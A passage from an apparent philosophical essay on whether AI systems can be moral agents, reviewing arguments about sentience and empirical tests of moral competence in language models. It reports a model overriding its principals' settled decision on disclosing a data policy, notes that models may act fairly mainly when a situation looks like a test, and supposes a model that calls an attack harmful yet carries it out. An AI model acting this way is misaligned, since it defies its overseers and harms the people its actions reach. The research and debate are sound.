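Two of the three board members think the program is safe, and two think it is fair, so the hospital buys it, although two of them wouldn't have bought it. If the hospital has a view about the program, that view isn't simply the view of most of its board. And if the program turns out to be unfair, people will blame the hospital, not just Ana.

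This seems to be a counterexample to Véliz and Himma, since a hospital presumably isn't conscious. They can reply that its members are. Ana, Ben and Cho know what pain is and can feel ashamed of what the hospital did. Semler acknowledges the difficulty and doesn't rely on companies, because the argument is meant to allow for agents that contain no consciousness.

The reply is fair, but it concedes that if the hospital is a moral agent, the thing responsible need not be the thing that feels. Véliz would have to say that it is enough for a moral agent to have parts that feel and that contribute to its decisions in the right way. Imagine replacing the board members, one at a time, with systems that voted and argued exactly as they did but felt nothing. The hospital would go on making the same decisions for the same stated reasons. Véliz would have to say that it stopped being a moral agent at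 some point, perhaps when the last person left, though its conduct had not changed. Someone who already thinks feeling is essential may accept this, but others may take it as a reason to doubt that the members' feelings mattered rather than their judgement.

One could also deny that companies are moral agents and say that blaming the hospital is a convenient way of blaming the people who run it. The board's vote makes that harder to believe but doesn't rule it out, because the members chose the voting rule and so may be to blame for its result.

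### Whether moral powers need sentience

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) use John Rawls's political philosophy to defend a conclusion like Semler's. Rawls held that people are free and equal citizens because they have two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act from them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of what is good in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system without sentience could in principle have both. They don't think any current AI system does, but they think it may soon be possible to design one that does.

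The hardest part of the first power is acting *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's reading, Rawls cared about the difference because he worried about citizens who obey fair rules only while it suits them and will stop as soon as they have enough power. A just citizen differs in that she would keep to the rules even when it was against her interests. Training could give a machine a firm disposition of this kind, whether or not it felt anything. People could test the machine more thoroughly than they can test each other, for example by putting copies of it in the majority in some simulated votes and in the minority in others.

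Reliability alone doesn't seem to be enough, though, since Kant's shopkeeper could be reliably fair without acting from fairness. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar partly answer this by suggesting that researchers may be able to look inside a model and find out whether principles of justice are what influence its decisions. That would be better evidence than any number of simulated votes. It also means the relevant description has to cover inner states as well as behaviour.

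The second power seems to require more feeling, since a conception of the good normally includes attachments to other people. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that the important part of an attachment is that somebody else's flourishing becomes one of your own aims. A machine could give another's flourishing that place in its decisions. They also imagine an artist whose conception of the good isn't about her feelings, because she devotes her life to her work and doesn't care whether it makes her happy.

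The artist still has feelings, so a critic can say that she values her work only because she can be moved by it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could answer that this relies on a disputed theory of value, and Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite disagreeing about such theories. That is a reasonable constraint on laws and constitutions, but it shows only that a liberal state perhaps shouldn't rely on Véliz's account of valuing, not that her account is wrong.

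Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do require a person to have lasting commitments and a stable character, which a system might lack even if it reasoned well. They doubt that a program that ran for a few minutes and kept no memories could be a person, because the moral powers belong to someone who exercises them over a whole life.

### Why Adam shouldn't sleep easily

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, also thinks a moral agent needs a life, but by this he means much more than memory and stable commitments. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who argued that ethics is personal in a way that science isn't.

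Sparrow describes a man, Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a philosopher who argued for much of his career that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. He left no instructions, so Adam, his only child, has to decide. Adam loves his father and is torn. A friend tells him about a phone app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that predicts very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. Adam consults the app, does what it suggests, and sleeps well that night.

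Sparrow contrasts this with two other cases. Brian uses an app to work out the compound interest on a mortgage. Charles has a car that won't always start, and he does what a reliable mechanic recommends without further thought. Neither seems to do anything wrong, and if the advice turns out to be bad, they can tell themselves that they made a sensible choice. But Adam seems shallow. If he later thinks the decision was wrong, he can't take comfort in having followed good advice, and his remorse will be about what *he* did.

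Sparrow's explanation is that anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him, but a moral problem belongs to the person who faces it, so Adam can't hand his to somebody else. Sparrow still thinks that there are right and wrong answers, and that Adam wouldn't be torn if there weren't. Whether Adam gets it right also depends partly on how he thinks about the problem, for example whether he does so compassionately or sentimentally.

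People ask for moral advice, and Sparrow agrees that they often should, but he thinks its force depends on who gives it. A person who has faced a similar decision, and who takes it seriously, can "stand behind" her words. Words that are wise when she says them may be banal when printed on a tea towel. Sparrow calls this *moral authority* and thinks machines can't have it, both because they haven't lived the kind of life that could show they understood what was at stake and because they lack faces and bodies that could express that understanding.

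### Acting well and giving advice

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story. Adam now has an AI companion, Hal, that has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide about his father, and time is running out. He considers tossing a coin. Nobody knew Zack better than Adam, and nobody knows Adam better than Hal, so he accepts Hal's offer of help. He realises he will have to live with the decision whatever Hal suggests. Gogoshin thinks we wouldn't criticise Adam for this, and that the responsibility would remain his.

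This seems right, and it suggests that the problem in the original story is that Adam stops thinking of the decision as his own, not that he uses an app. He would have seemed just as shallow if he had telephoned a panel of human ethicists, done what they said, and slept just as well.

But Hal's success doesn't show that it has moral authority. Hal predicts what would fit Adam's values, which is a fact about Adam, and Sparrow already accepts that facts can help. Gogoshin also argues that a message on a tea towel may be worth taking seriously even if we know nothing about who wrote it. That is true, but Sparrow can reply that the seriousness has to come from the reader.

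Moral authority matters for giving advice, but a moral agent doesn't have to be a good adviser. A newly qualified nurse may have little to tell Adam about losing a parent, but she can still do the right thing for her patients, and for the right reasons. Huckleberry Finn would have been a poor source of moral advice on the night he protected Jim, since he believed he was doing wrong. So even if machines could never have moral authority, they might still be able to act morally. In the doctoral thesis, Semler similarly argues that a lack of consciousness wouldn't prevent a machine from being a moral agent but would keep it out of some roles in the moral community, which might include comforting or advising Adam.

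In a separate argument about acting, Sparrow claims that a machine's decisions aren't decisions *for it*, because we can't make sense of its feeling remorse. To do so, we would have to imagine that guilt had blighted its life, or that forgiveness had transformed it. We would also need a way to tell real remorse from pretence. We usually see remorse in people's faces rather than infer it from evidence. But Sparrow argues that no amount of output from a machine could remove the doubt about what lay behind it, so we would have no grounds for attributing remorse to the machine at all.

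Gogoshin replies that people may detect what matters morally, and be moved by it, without being able to feel remorse. People also usually find it harder to do the right thing than to know what it is, because they are weak-willed, selfish or inattentive, and a machine might be better at doing what it has identified as right. This last point doesn't help much, because the bed program has no temptations to resist.

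The reply about remorse is stronger. Suppose a machine gave Q the bed because of a mistake it could have avoided, and P died. The machine might admit the mistake, explain to P's family why what it did was wrong, try to make amends, and take more care over every later decision. Semler describes a zombie that does much the same after harming somebody, and asks why it shouldn't count as responsible. If Sparrow answers that the machine doesn't feel bad, his argument becomes a version of Véliz's. If he answers that we could never be sure the machine was sincere, our uncertainty wouldn't show that it lacked remorse.

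A description of the machine's present workings couldn't include everything Sparrow asks for, because a life consists partly of past events and relationships with other people. A functional description could cover more if it included the machine's history and the people who had trusted, blamed and forgiven it. It could also include remorse, if remorse is mainly a judgement about what one has done and a change in how one acts afterwards. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that the Stoics held a view of this kind, in which an emotion is an acceptance that something is good or bad. But Sparrow clearly means something that hurts, and whether a functional description can include that depends, as it does for Véliz, on whether pain is anything more than its functional role.

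## What tests of language models show about moral competence

Nobody has a reliable test for whether a language model feels anything, so experiments can't yet settle the dispute between Véliz and Semler. But most accounts of moral agency also require an agent to notice what matters in a situation, judge accordingly, and act on that judgement. Researchers can test for these abilities, and recent results look contradictory at first.

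### Performance and competence

A language model asked which patient should get a hospital's last bed will probably give a sensible answer and sensible reasons for it. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at his university, that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, even the reasoning in the *New York Times*'s ethics column. Models would therefore probably do well in a comparative moral Turing test.

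May, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities argued in *Nature* in 2026 that such results are weaker evidence than they seem. They distinguish *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The stored-answers program, which looks up what a panel of doctors decided, performs perfectly on its 500 cases but has no moral competence.

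Performance is harder to distinguish from competence in a language model, because the model has learned from most of the dilemmas philosophers have published and the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues call this the *facsimile problem*. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that nothing in the design of these models guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning given in that answer. Asking a model to justify itself may not help, since leading models now argue more persuasively than expert human debaters and can make a bad justification sound good.

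Haas and colleagues recommend new questions that a model can't answer by recalling familiar ones. Testers should also vary each question in ways that matter morally and in ways that don't. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Testers should vary the format too, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Norms also differ between cultures, and Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve that problem.

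Competence in this sense is close to Arpaly's requirement for moral worth, which is that the agent acts for the reasons that make the act right. Many philosophers require more for moral agency. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a stronger sense of "moral competence" that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and holds that current models lack it. A model could pass every test that Haas and colleagues propose without meeting Véliz's requirements for moral agency.

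### Knowing which considerations matter

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a test meant to grade models' moral reasoning rather than their verdicts. Experts in moral philosophy, 53 in all, wrote a marking scheme, or *rubric*, for each of 1,000 dilemmas. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total, weighted from −3 to +3. A rubric for the hospital bed dilemma might give +3 for considering whether each patient wants treatment, +1 for suggesting other care for the patient who doesn't get the bed, and −3 for advising the staff to lie to a family. A perfect answer meets every positive criterion and no negative one. Another language model marks the answers.

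Chiu and colleagues used 500 of the cases to grade the reasoning that models wrote before answering. The models were good at avoiding harmful advice, satisfying between 72.0% and 85.5% of the criteria for this. They were worse at explaining how conflicting considerations affect each other, with scores ranging from 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.1% for a large Qwen3 model. Models' scores on mathematics and coding tests didn't predict how well they did. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote out more of their reasoning, so the scores may partly measure how thorough the written reasoning is.

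Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, blame the test for much of the poor performance. A good discussion of a dilemma doesn't mention everything relevant, so a model may leave out a consideration that it could easily have identified. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the task that the experts had done, which was to write the rubric. They then had the marking model check whether each point in the expert's rubric also appeared in the model's. On a sample of 100 cases, the results were:

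| Model | Expert content in the model's rubric (%) | Score for its open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The last four models are small and fairly old, yet their rubrics captured about as much as those of the three leading models. Perhaps most of the relevant moral knowledge is easy to learn from text, but the check may also be too lenient. It counts a match if the same underlying point appears somewhere in the model's list, while in the original marking an answer has to meet a criterion as the expert worded it. Zhu and Lazar don't report how much of one philosopher's rubric a second philosopher's would capture, which would be a helpful comparison.

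They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were more specific than MoReBench's own instructions allow. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score for open answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria seem unfair because they bundled several demands together. But on the revised test, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test hardly distinguishes models that differ greatly in other ways.

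The models' rubrics also contained 5,748 unmatched points, more than twice the experts' 2,542, even though Zhu and Lazar chose cases to favour the experts. However, 2,559 of the models' unmatched points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers wouldn't count such advice as a substantive moral consideration.

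These results are good evidence that models have much of the knowledge Semler thinks a moral agent needs, including what counts for and against an act. They don't show that a model uses this knowledge when nobody has asked it to list such considerations. Zhu and Lazar say their results leave open whether models judge for the right sort of reasons.

### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, use the term *moral sensitivity* for the ability to notice morally relevant details. For example, a nurse reading a 40-page chart may have to spot, without warning, the one line recording that the patient has refused intensive care. A model asked to write a rubric for a moral dilemma has already been told that the case is a moral one. They point out that published dilemmas also leave the reader little to notice, because they omit irrelevant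 details and use words like "steal" and "lie".

Two experiments tested six models. In the first, models and members of the public responded to 12 dilemmas from earlier research. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without being told how a philosopher would mark them. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five tasks, and four did significantly better at identifying relevant features.

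The second experiment used 12 new stories with irrelevant details added and morally loaded words removed. Three models did significantly worse than the human answers at identifying which features mattered, and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results changed the most. Converted into percentages, Kilov and colleagues' estimates imply that people would prefer its list of features to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. The models remained about as good as people at giving reasons for the features they had found and at drawing conclusions from them.

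Unlike the old stories, the new ones hid the relevant features and couldn't have appeared in the models' training data. We therefore can't tell how much of the decline came from failing to notice those features and how much from the loss of familiar material. The human standard was also rather high, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer.

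*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about eight newer models. The researchers generated 1,000 short cases and added distractions, such as an emotional story about something else, irrelevant details, or an unrelated chat. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of each case with and without the distraction, and measured how similar the two lists were in meaning. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same.

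Newer models may be better at this, but the cases were also easier in one respect. The researchers selected those that scored highest on a dictionary of moral vocabulary, to get the clearest examples, whereas in 2025 they had removed such vocabulary. A model might notice a word like "betrayed" among any amount of irrelevant detail and still miss a refusal that a chart records in neutral language. The method also measures only whether a model's answers stay the same, so a model that overlooked consent in both versions would look stable. The researchers therefore have to rely on earlier evidence that models do well on simple cases.

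Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, found that the rate of harmful decisions was 4.4 percentage points higher when models had to infer a person's social group from clues than when the text stated it. The difference persisted when models inferred the group correctly. One explanation is that an explicit label makes the case look like a test for prejudice, and models respond to that as well as to the person. If so, some of their fairness resembles that of Kant's shopkeeper. The effect is fairly small, though, and it doesn't show that models have no concern for fairness in the other cases.

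### Changes that shouldn't matter

An agent that responds to moral reasons should reach the same verdict when only the wording changes. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested this in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* by giving nine models simulated jobs in which they had to take an action rather than describe one. In one simulation, a model monitoring an industrial plant detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but an engineer asks it to intervene at once. In another, a model giving technical support must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial company asks about its data policies, and the model must decide whether to answer directly or give a link.

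For each simulation, Libert and colleagues wrote five versions that differed only in wording and combined each with five levels of stakes, such as a larger leak or a higher price. They ran every combination 100 times. If a model intervened in 95 of 100 runs with one wording and 20 of 100 with another, the gap would be 75 percentage points. The largest gap was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points.

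The models also responded to things that did matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and simulation, raising the stakes moved the model's choices steadily in one direction or left them nearly unchanged. Models that did well in one simulation often did badly in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 overall for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the question about data.

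Libert and colleagues go too far in suggesting that agents built on language models may not yet be the kind of thing that can follow human values. They chose dilemmas with two defensible answers, and if two options are about equally good, it may not matter much that something trivial decides between them. Their evidence about easier decisions is more worrying. In some versions of the dilemmas, everyone involved preferred the same option and the people in charge had permitted it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still sometimes insisted on telling a customer about a data policy, even after the legal team had said the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

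Consistency isn't enough for competence either. The bed program would pass the test of wording perfectly, because it takes no words as input, but it would still admit patients who had refused. Libert and colleagues accept that a system might score well by following rigid rules, and present their test as a minimum standard.

They also don't show whether a model has a settled policy that the wording disturbs, or no policy beyond its varying responses. As with the computer whose chip overheats, behaviour alone won't settle the question, so researchers would have to find out what happens inside the models.

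Wording may affect how models weigh considerations more than which ones they notice. Zhu and Lazar report that, in a study by Shaw and colleagues, irrelevant emotional stories shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Kilov and colleagues used stories from the same collection in 2026 and found that models still named much the same features. The two studies used different cases, so the comparison is only suggestive. People can also recognise everything that counts for and against a decision and still let a bad mood determine what they choose.

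### From judgement to action

Folk morality contains output clauses, which say that people who judge an act wrong tend to avoid it. Tests that ask a model only for judgements can't show whether it tends to avoid the acts it judges wrong. According to *Position* (2026), most evaluations don't even check whether the reasoning a model gives supports its final decision.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas. They classified more than 600 responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment (stage 1) through respect for social rules (stage 4) to universal principles (stage 6). In 86% of responses, the reasoning was at stage 5 or 6, whereas about half of human reasoning is at stage 4. Some models gave stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that fitted stages 3 or 4 better.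 This mismatch was largest in mid-sized models and smallest in two large models whose training emphasised reasoning.

Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned to sound morally mature. Their data support a milder conclusion, since justifications and choices were fairly closely associated across all the models (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). It is also hard to assign a stage to a choice. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man might steal a drug to save his wife because he fears her family's anger or because he thinks life matters more than property, so the theft alone doesn't show which stage he is at. Other language models did the classifying, and the same mature-sounding phrases may have influenced their classifications. Finally, the "choices" were what the models said they would do, so the study compares two pieces of text.

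A model's judgements might also conflict with its actions. For example, a model might tell researchers that an attack on a computer system would be harmful, yet carry out the attack in a test. In their 2025 paper, Kilov and colleagues noted that earlier research suggested a gap between models' ability to discuss moral concepts and their ability to apply them consistently in decisions.

A strict internalist would explain such a case by saying that the model never sincerely judged the attack wrong. An externalist can say that it did but wasn't moved by that judgment. Jackson and Pettit distinguish two ways of holding a moral belief, and the model seems to have held this one intellectually, without the dispositions that usually go with it. Or the model may not have considered whether the attack was wrong while carrying it out, though it would have recognised that it was if asked. Floridi and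 Sanders don't need to choose between these explanations, because on their definition a model that carries out harmful attacks isn't good, whatever it says about them.

Such a case wouldn't show that the model can't act on moral judgements, because it might do so in other situations. But the possibility of one gives a hospital good reason not to treat a model's answers to an ethics questionnaire as evidence of what it will do with access to the hospital's computers.

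### Looking inside the models

If moral competence and an imitation of it can produce the same outputs, the next step is to examine how a model produces them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) does this for 14 models, using a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

When a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Yu and colleagues collected a model's activations for short stories about care and for stories about other things, and subtracted one average from the other:

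care direction = average for care stories − average for other stories

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers. If the average was (3, 1) for care stories and (1, 1) for the others, the difference would be (2, 0). Only the first number distinguishes care stories, so the model represents a text with a high first number as being about care. Researchers can also *steer* the model by increasing that number while the model is running, and see what changes.

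Yu and colleagues found directions for all five concerns, even in models trained only to predict text. The directions also distinguished Reddit posts that people had labelled as about each concern, although some did so only weakly. Steering gave clearer results. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, pushing the activations along a direction steadily raised the model's score for that concern on a moral questionnaire, and pushing the other way lowered it.

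The models represent kinds of moral concern in a general way, and these representations affect what they say. This is evidence against the crudest version of the facsimile problem, in which a model just repeats sentences it has read. For a functionalist about the mind, it is the right kind of evidence, because it concerns what causes inner states and what those states cause.

The experiment measures only which concerns a model's answers emphasise. It doesn't test whether the model can tell a right act from a wrong one in a new case, or whether steering would change what it does. A model can also represent care without caring. Véliz's psychopaths can report what other people think is wrong, so their brains must represent it somehow. Yudkowsky's pebble-sorter would also need an accurate model of human morality to predict what humans would do next. A system that learns to predict human writing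 has the same need, so we would expect to find such representations in it whether or not it had moral aims of its own.

A more telling experiment would start with a model that recommends P over Q when Q has refused treatment. Researchers would locate the model's representation of the refusal, alter only that, and see whether the recommendation switched to Q. If it did, the refusal would have helped produce the original recommendation, and this kind of fact distinguishes the medical program from the billing program.

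### Whether people would pass

People do not meet some of these standards. Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write good answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas in MoReBench. Two sets of answers, which argued for opposite conclusions, averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. A model that scores well below 1 may therefore be reasoning as well as a moral philosopher. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, the people comparing the answers judged professional philosophers to have done no better than members of the public on any of the five tasks.

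Libert and colleagues didn't test any people, and doing so fairly would be difficult because a person, unlike a model, can't face the same decision 100 times without remembering the earlier ones. Researchers could give each wording to a different group of people, but that would measure how opinions shift between groups, not whether any individual is consistent. Irrelevant influences also affect human moral judgement, though perhaps less than they affect models. Zhu and Lazar mention a study by Cheung and colleagues which found that language models show amplified versions of human biases in moral decisions.

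People also fail to act on their judgements. Someone who says that lying is wrong and then lies to a friend is still a moral agent, and we blame her partly because she knew better. So if a model called an attack harmful and then carried it out, that alone wouldn't show that it lacks moral agency. But we have other evidence that the liar cares about honesty, such as her embarrassment when the friend finds out and her efforts to make up for it. Researchers have much less evidence of this kind about models, and a model's apology could itself be an imitation.

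The fairness of these tests to models also depends on what we want to know. If ordinary people would fail a test, passing it can't be a requirement for being a moral agent. But a hospital choosing a system to allocate beds can reasonably set a higher standard. A doctor swayed by the wording of a referral affects her own patients, and her colleagues may correct her, whereas a model used by hundreds of hospitals could make the same mistake in all of them. By December 2026, companies had released stronger models than the ones in these studies, so a hospital would need to test the model it planned to use.
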